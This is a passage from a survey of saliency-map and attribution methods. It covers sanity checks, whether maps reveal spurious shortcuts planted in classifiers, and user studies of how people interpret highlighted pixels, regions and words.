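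*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the original checks depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map for a trained network and an uninformative map for a random one may both highlight it. The paper uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to identify the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those for a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the check. Guided backpropagation's failure on the original checks is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first seemed. However, a method whose map barely changes when the weights are random is still a poor choice for finding faults in a network.

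### Does XRAI pass?

Kapishnikov and colleagues state that XRAI passes these checks and give two reasons. First, XRAI is computed from integrated gradients, so if those depend on the model, XRAI must too. They cite an analysis that found no correlation between integrated gradients for random and trained networks. Second, they show maps of handwritten digits for a network trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels. With black and white baselines, the map for the correctly trained network highlights the digit, and the map for the other looks random.

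The digit maps show integrated gradients for single pixels, so they do not test XRAI's use of regions, the step that makes it different. They also involve random labels rather than random weights. The white baseline removes one problem, because black background pixels no longer score zero automatically.

XRAI adds up signed scores, and the signs changed most in the earlier checks, so its ranking of regions probably changes when the weights are random. But its dependence on those scores doesn't guarantee a change, because pooling them can hide a difference. If two pixels in a segment score 5 and −5 for the trained network and 2 and −2 for the random one, the segment averages 0 for both.

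XRAI's region outlines stay the same when the network is random, because the segmentation algorithm uses only the photograph. Suppose a picture has three segments: a dog, some grass and the sky. A random network gives each segment a meaningless average attribution, but the map still shows three neatly outlined objects. If every order is equally likely, the dog ranks first a third of the time, and the map then looks like a good explanation. A speckled pixel map for the same network would at least look doubtful. LIME's superpixels have the same weakness.

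A fair check would randomize the model's weights, run XRAI in full, and compare the ranking of the regions before and after for many photographs. Comparing the maps as pictures would overstate their similarity, since they share the same region outlines.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In the tests so far, the experimenter knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps would also alert a user who didn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognize ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a network flawed if, when they added the signal to images of other classes, it assigned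 more than 85% of them to the class that had the signal in training. They called a network normal if this figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for hand X-rays. The ideal map highlights only the planted signal.

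| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Flawed network on blurred images, and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

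The maps highlight a tag that the network relies on, but they also tend to highlight one that it ignores. For the dog photographs, the ideal map is blank except for the tag, and the plain gradient's maps matched it better for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). The measure may explain part of this, because any mostly blank map will resemble the ideal. Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. Covering the tag and running the network again is a better test.

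A user who has only untagged images is in a worse position. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same maps for both networks, which fits its failure with random weights. The other methods give different maps, but the user has no normal network to compare with, and the maps would differ somewhat even between two normal networks trained separately.

None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. A blurred background has no distinct object to highlight. The same is true of the sepia tint, which Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME could not explain.

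Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or XRAI, but one of their side experiments is relevant to both. They ran segmentation algorithms on the altered images to see whether the planted signal became its own segment. Segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur, and it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images. In the other 75%, a region method could at best highlight the tag together with part of its surroundings, which a reader could mistake for a highlight on the hand. The identification codes on scanned documents caused similar trouble for superpixels.

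The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. They told some participants about possible shortcuts. With no explanation, the median rating for a flawed network was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not people knew about the shortcuts, so the maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew about the shortcuts and used a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names, such as "tag".

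*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from networks trained with and without a shortcut. A difference between the two shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not that a person with only the flawed network could find it.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that users who already suspect a shortcut compute maps on images that contain it, for the class it is linked to. A map for another class, or for an image without the shortcut, may show nothing unusual even if the network is badly flawed.

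### Planted rules and natural ones

Some natural shortcuts closely resemble the planted tokens. The word "Posting", which LIME highlighted in the newsgroup messages, was slightly more common than the tokens Bastings and colleagues planted, and it predicted the label almost as reliably. The planted rule applied to about 17% of the training texts and had no exceptions. Planted pairs of tokens also have natural counterparts. Classifiers trained on long film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text, although "3" alone is weak evidence of the label.

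The planted tokens were new to the model, so it learned them only as signs of a label, whereas a natural shortcut such as "eastwood" already has a meaning from pre-training and appears in reviews of both kinds. Other natural shortcuts are not tied to particular words. For example, a model comparing two sentences may rely on how many words they share. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights, and they recommend repeating their procedure for other types of shortcuts.

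In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) argue that earlier tests used only extreme shortcuts. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which they had planted actors' names, linking one "good" actor with positive reviews and one "bad" actor with negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. The table shows the model's accuracy on test reviews when the researchers swapped the names.

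| Reviews | Original name | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even when they appeared in only 0.1% and matched the correct label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points. A shortcut can therefore affect predictions even if it is much rarer and less consistent than the tokens Bastings and colleagues planted.

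Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, mainly in the language model's last layers. Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens. The researchers gave the model a review with a neutral name but copied in the signals that the "bad" actor's name had sent through those heads. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. They used these heads to build an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, which they report is particularly effective at detecting shortcuts. Since the heads account for only part of the effect, the method could miss shortcuts that work in other ways.

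More realistic shortcuts make the right answer less certain. A planted token that decides every label should rank highest in every map, but an actor's name may change the verdict in only some reviews. In the rest, the reviewer's own words outweigh the name, so a map that ranks the name low may be correct. Swapping the name in each review and measuring how much the output changes would show which maps should highlight it.

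## Studies of people reading the highlights

Researchers test whether highlights help people by giving them a task, such as choosing between two models or predicting a model's next answer, and measuring how well they do it. The results depend heavily on the task, and people misread highlights in ways that no test of faithfulness would reveal.

### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with crowd workers, using newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many of the words that wouldn't help outside the newsgroups removed. To test which classifier worked better outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

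| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Judging the classifiers by their performance on the test posts would lead someone to choose the worse one. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw the two classifiers side by side, each with six posts and up to six highlighted words per post, and said which would do better in the real world. Each of four groups of 100 workers saw a different combination of highlighting method (LIME or the greedy procedure that removes one word at a time) and post selection (random or submodular pick).

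All four groups were good at finding the better classifier. Workers did better with LIME than with the greedy procedure, and better with posts chosen by submodular pick than with posts drawn at random. The study had no comparison group without highlights, though the posts alone would have given workers little basis for a choice. The task also suited word highlights well, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

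In a second experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Each worker looked at ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained it without those words. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round, five new workers revised each of these in the second, and a third round brought the total to 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the posts.

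With submodular pick, three rounds removed 200 words on average and took just under 11 minutes. Of those words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers, so the workers largely agreed on which words were irrelevant. No comparison group marked words in posts without highlights, so some of the improvement may have come from simply asking people to mark words, although LIME did direct them to words that affected the predictions.

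### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known test of LIME on people, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's superpixels and answered again. Three independent readers decided whether each answer mentioned snow or the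 background.

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample was small, and no control group looked at the pictures twice without maps, so some students may have reconsidered because they heard the same question again. The flaw that Ribeiro and colleagues planted was also large and easy to name, and almost half of the students suspected it before they saw any map. Less obvious flaws may be harder to find, as with the blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues planted.

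### Learning to predict a model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the husky and wolf test with separate groups, one of which saw no maps. They tested six methods, with maps ranging from single-pixel detail to coarse, but did not include LIME.

Participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a map for each. They then predicted the model's output for seven new photographs without maps. They repeated this cycle three times. Colin and colleagues withheld the maps during the test because a map can give away the prediction without teaching anyone how the model works. A method's usefulness is its group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, so a score of 1 means the maps didn't help. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually, computed without the model.

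Each of the three tasks had about 30 people per group. In the first, the model relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. The second used leaves from two plant families that differ in fine details such as veins and margins. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no maps.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
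|---|---|---|---|
| Control, without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last session of the husky and wolf task, the Grad-CAM group predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for the group without maps. This is stronger evidence that maps can reveal a model's reliance on snow than the original experiment provided.

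Colin and colleagues suggest that a map works better when its level of detail matches the size of the cue. A gradient map, which scores individual pixels, breaks a large patch of snow into many small bright spots, so a viewer cannot tell whether the cue is the whole patch or some pattern within it. Grad-CAM and occlusion highlight the patch as one area, but they are too coarse to pick out a vein on the leaves.

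The results support the first half of this idea better than the second. On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM did much better than every pixel map. On the leaves, Grad-CAM and occlusion were only 0.03 behind the best methods, a gap too small to show that pixel maps are better for fine cues. SmoothGrad also did almost as well as occlusion on huskies and wolves, although it scores single pixels. Much of coarse maps' advantage may therefore come from removing speckle, which does not require regions.

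None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues argue that a map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features of those parts do. If it highlights the ears of both animals, the viewer still does not know which feature of the ears matters. They measured how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked and found that methods were generally less useful when the patches were more alike. The pattern has exceptions. Integrated gradients helped with the leaves, even though its leaf patches were slightly more alike than any method's fox patches. If the explanation is right, highlighting larger regions would not help with the foxes, because it also shows only where the evidence is.

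Scores on removal tests such as deletion and insertion did not predict how useful a map was to people. Methods that scored well on deletion were, if anything, slightly less useful. Simpler maps, as measured by the size of the compressed image file, were more useful in the husky and wolf task, but there was no clear pattern in the other two tasks.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a similarly mixed result for another method, which passes relevance scores back through the network. The maps helped people learn about some image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images.

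### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people know when to reject a model's advice. The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers for each combination of method and task. The photographs showed similar species of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds.

Their methods included Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that collects evidence from small areas of the photograph, adds it up for each class, and predicts the class with the highest total. BagNet's heat map shows this evidence directly. In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw maps for four classes and picked the correct class, then the class they thought the model had predicted.

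| Result on bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Picked the model's prediction when the model was right | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Picked the model's prediction when the model was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% |

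When the model was wrong, workers using Grad-CAM found the correct class among four only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing, so the maps gave little help when workers most needed it. Workers also accepted about two-thirds of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation. However, no group judged predictions without explanations, so workers may have accepted most predictions by default.

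BagNet's maps are faithful by construction, and its prediction is the class whose map shows the most evidence. Workers identified that prediction only half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. People cannot add up many small scores by eye, so a printed total beside each map would probably help more than a better heat map.

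Two other methods, which match parts of a photograph to examples from the training data, were no better than BagNet at keeping workers from accepting most wrong predictions. *HIVE*'s results for these methods are less certain, though. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for hiding the scores such models compute and not following their actual steps.

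The workers still valued explanations. They would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared having a map with having none. In at least one comparison, 26 of these 47 studies found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. When the task was to understand the model, maps usually helped only if its prediction was wrong, whereas when the task was to classify the image, they usually helped only if the model was right. The classification result is worrying if maps are meant to protect users from a model's mistakes. The evidence is also uneven, since only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses.

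### Guessing a text classifier's answer

Highlighted words are better at helping people predict a model's mistakes, at least for sentiment. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowd workers film reviews and newsgroup posts with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted, and asked them to guess which class a small neural network had predicted. Nguyen warned them that the network could be wrong and included many texts it had misclassified. Someone who ignored the highlights and judged every text correctly would have matched the network's answer on 62% of the reviews and 69% of the posts.

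| Highlighted words | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts | Misclassified reviews, 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 62% | 47% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85% | 76% | 80% |
| Removing one word at a time | 87% | 74% | 81% |
| Gradient | 85% | 79% | 77% |

With enough copies, LIME was about as useful as the gradient, but no better. Both methods scored single words here, so the comparison doesn't show whether the size of the units matters.

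Workers succeeded on misclassified reviews because highlighted words such as "hilarious" and "funniest" are clearly positive, so they could infer the prediction without learning anything general about the network. Colin and colleagues withheld maps during their tests to rule this out. For one review that the network wrongly classified as positive, the highlights included "quentin" and "clint", which the network had learned to associate with praise. Most workers guessed wrong, because an accurate highlight on a name does not show whether the name counted toward a positive or negative prediction.

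Highlighting 20 words instead of 10 lowered accuracy on film reviews by 1 to 3 percentage points for the three best methods and raised it on newsgroup posts by 2 to 4, averaged over right and wrong predictions. Nguyen suggests that a few words are often enough to reveal sentiment, while evidence about topic tends to be spread over more words. The best number of words to highlight therefore probably depends on the task.

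Nguyen also compared the workers' accuracy with an automatic score, the average drop in the predicted class's probability as the top ten words are removed one after another. For film reviews, the two were positively correlated, but only at 0.15 to 0.37. For one group of newsgroup posts, the correlation was slightly negative. In a separate example, the network misclassified a post from the atheist newsgroup as Christian. The highlights included "seminary", "thank" and "question", which were more common in the Christian newsgroup, but the text was plainly from the atheist one, and the workers guessed atheism. Deleting a small share of the words changed the prediction, so the highlights did well on a related automatic test, but they made no sense to someone who did not know the training data.

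People did notice large errors in the highlights. When Nguyen replaced two of the gradient's top ten words with random ones, readers' accuracy on film reviews fell from 86% to 80%, and with eight replaced, it fell to 65%. Removal tests can therefore screen out poor methods for text, but they are too weak to choose among good ones.

### Misreading the colours

Highlights can also mislead people who take them at face value. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded in red. The workers believed the shading explained a sentiment classifier. In each sentence, they rated one word from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model, for a total of 7,500 ratings.

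The shading was random and different for every worker, so a word's colour was unrelated to its length or meaning. A worker who read the map as intended would have based the ratings on colour alone. To look for other influences, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, such as colour or word length. The model also accounts for workers who tend to give high ratings and sentences that tend to receive them.

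They then repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, using a supposed fact-checking model and random scores, and again in English, using real integrated gradients scores.

| Factor | Where it significantly affected ratings |
|---|---|
| Colour | All three experiments |
| Word length | All three experiments |
| Sentence length | Both experiments with random scores |
| Position in the series of 150 sentences | Both experiments with random scores |
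| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Both English experiments |
| Word's own sentiment | First English experiment |
| Word frequency | Second English experiment |
| Position in the sentence, capital letters, grammatical role | German experiment |

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people were mostly reading the maps correctly. With so many factors tested, a few results that appeared only once may be due to chance, but word length had an effect every time. In the first experiment, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, they levelled off at about 15 letters. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a long word.

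Ratings also rose as the workers saw more sentences, and workers gave higher ratings to words in short sentences. They judged strongly positive or negative words to be more important than the colour indicated. Their comments suggest that this was because some mixed their own opinion of a word's importance with the model's. Others said they judged each colour against the rest of the sentence. Some treated very pale words as fundamentally different from white ones, although their scores were almost the same.

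Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies alongside the integrated gradients scores. One replaced the shading with a bar above each word, drawn in a separate area with fixed marks for 0 and 1, so that long words no longer received more ink. This almost eliminated the effect of word length. The other kept the shading but adjusted it, using the first experiment to predict how people would misjudge each word's importance. It darkened words that people were likely to underrate and lightened words they were likely to overrate. This removed the drift over the series of sentences, but it replaced one distortion from word length with another just as large. Neither remedy fixed most of the other effects.

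If a larger coloured area makes a word seem more important, the problem may be worse for sentences and image regions. Words differ in length by a few letters, while one sentence can be ten times as long as another, and one image region can cover a hundred times the area of its neighbour. Schuff and colleagues tested only words, so this is a conjecture, but showing scores as bars or numbers would be a sensible precaution for sentences and phrases.

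### Words that belong together

A word's neighbours also affect how people interpret its highlighting. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeats the procedure with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and 100 participants, 64 shown random scores and 36 shown SHAP scores. It confirms the effect of word length. The new analysis tests whether the colour of an adjacent word changes a word's rating, and whether the effect depends on the two words forming a phrase, such as "ice hockey".

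With random scores, the importance of the left-hand word of a phrase spread to its neighbour. If "ice" was dark and "hockey" was of medium strength, people tended to rate "hockey" higher than its own colour justified. When two neighbouring words were unrelated, a word looked less important beside a darker one. With SHAP scores, the right-hand word of a phrase affected ratings instead, and it could raise or lower them. The evidence for any particular pattern is weak, because the two experiments differed and two of the three significant effects with random scores only just passed the usual threshold. In both experiments, however, people did not read the words of a phrase separately.

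The paper questions whether highlights should keep scoring single words. If "New York" had one colour, readers could not misread a difference between "New" and "York", and the highlight would match how people read the name. This supports using phrases, as MExGen and similar methods do. However, the experiments never showed anyone a highlighted phrase, so they show a fault in word maps but not that phrase maps are better.

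### Adding a written explanation

Another way to make many small scores readable is to describe them in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this for OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. One page shows the full table of attributions for a prompt and its answer. A larger model writes a short explanation based on an image of the table and a list of its highest scores. Two other pages show what happens inside OLMo-2.

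Eighteen computer science students tried all three pages. They rated the attribution page significantly lower than the other two, and its heat map had the study's lowest median score for ease of use, 3 out of 5. In interviews, students said they found static displays such as heat maps confusing and preferred ones they could explore.

They nevertheless answered almost all the comprehension questions correctly. Novices averaged 95%, students with some experience 98%, and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the written explanations helped novices keep up. But they report no results for students who saw the heat maps without text, and the questions may have been easy. With only 18 participants and scores this close to the maximum, the study was unlikely to show a difference between levels of experience.

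The text can also introduce errors. A program checked the explanations of the attribution tables against the underlying scores and confirmed 181 of 204 claims, or 89%, but the scores don't fully support some of the confirmed claims. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one explanation was that the token "The" mattered because it set a formal tone. The program confirmed this claim because the token's score was above a threshold, but a high score is not evidence about tone. Adding a fluent reason like this makes an explanation more plausible than the heat map it describes, but less faithful to that map.

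### Are regions easier to read than pixels?

LIME and XRAI are appealing largely because people are thought to understand regions more easily than pixels. None of the image experiments above tests this directly by giving some people pixel maps and others LIME or XRAI regions. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people LIME's superpixels without comparing them with another method, while Colin and colleagues compared pixel maps with Grad-CAM and occlusion. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) compares LIME with Grad-CAM, which is also coarse, and with a method that states in words which features would have to change. People rated the verbal method the most useful, perhaps because they did not have to interpret a picture.

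To illustrate how the methods' highlights differ, Müller prints the most relevant 5% of a lighthouse photograph according to Grad-CAM, XRAI and integrated gradients. About 10% of the reviewed studies used LIME, compared with 57% for Grad-CAM. Müller found that the choice of method and display had surprisingly little effect on performance overall.

The evidence that LIME and XRAI maps are easier to read is therefore mainly indirect. Coarse maps helped people most when the model relied on a large patch of background, and people struggled to add up the small scores in BagNet's maps. It is reasonable to expect LIME and XRAI to share the advantage of coarse maps and avoid the difficulty with BagNet's. The sharp outlines of their regions could also help viewers name what is highlighted, or they could make a meaningless ranking look deliberate.

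Colin and colleagues' procedure could separate these possibilities. One group would learn from integrated gradients maps and another from XRAI maps made from the same pixel scores, so only the pooling would differ. A third group would see XRAI regions ranked from random scores. If the second group predicted the model's outputs better than the first, regions would have helped people understand the model. If the third group were as confident in its predictions as the second but less accurate, the outlines would be creating confidence that the scores did not justify.
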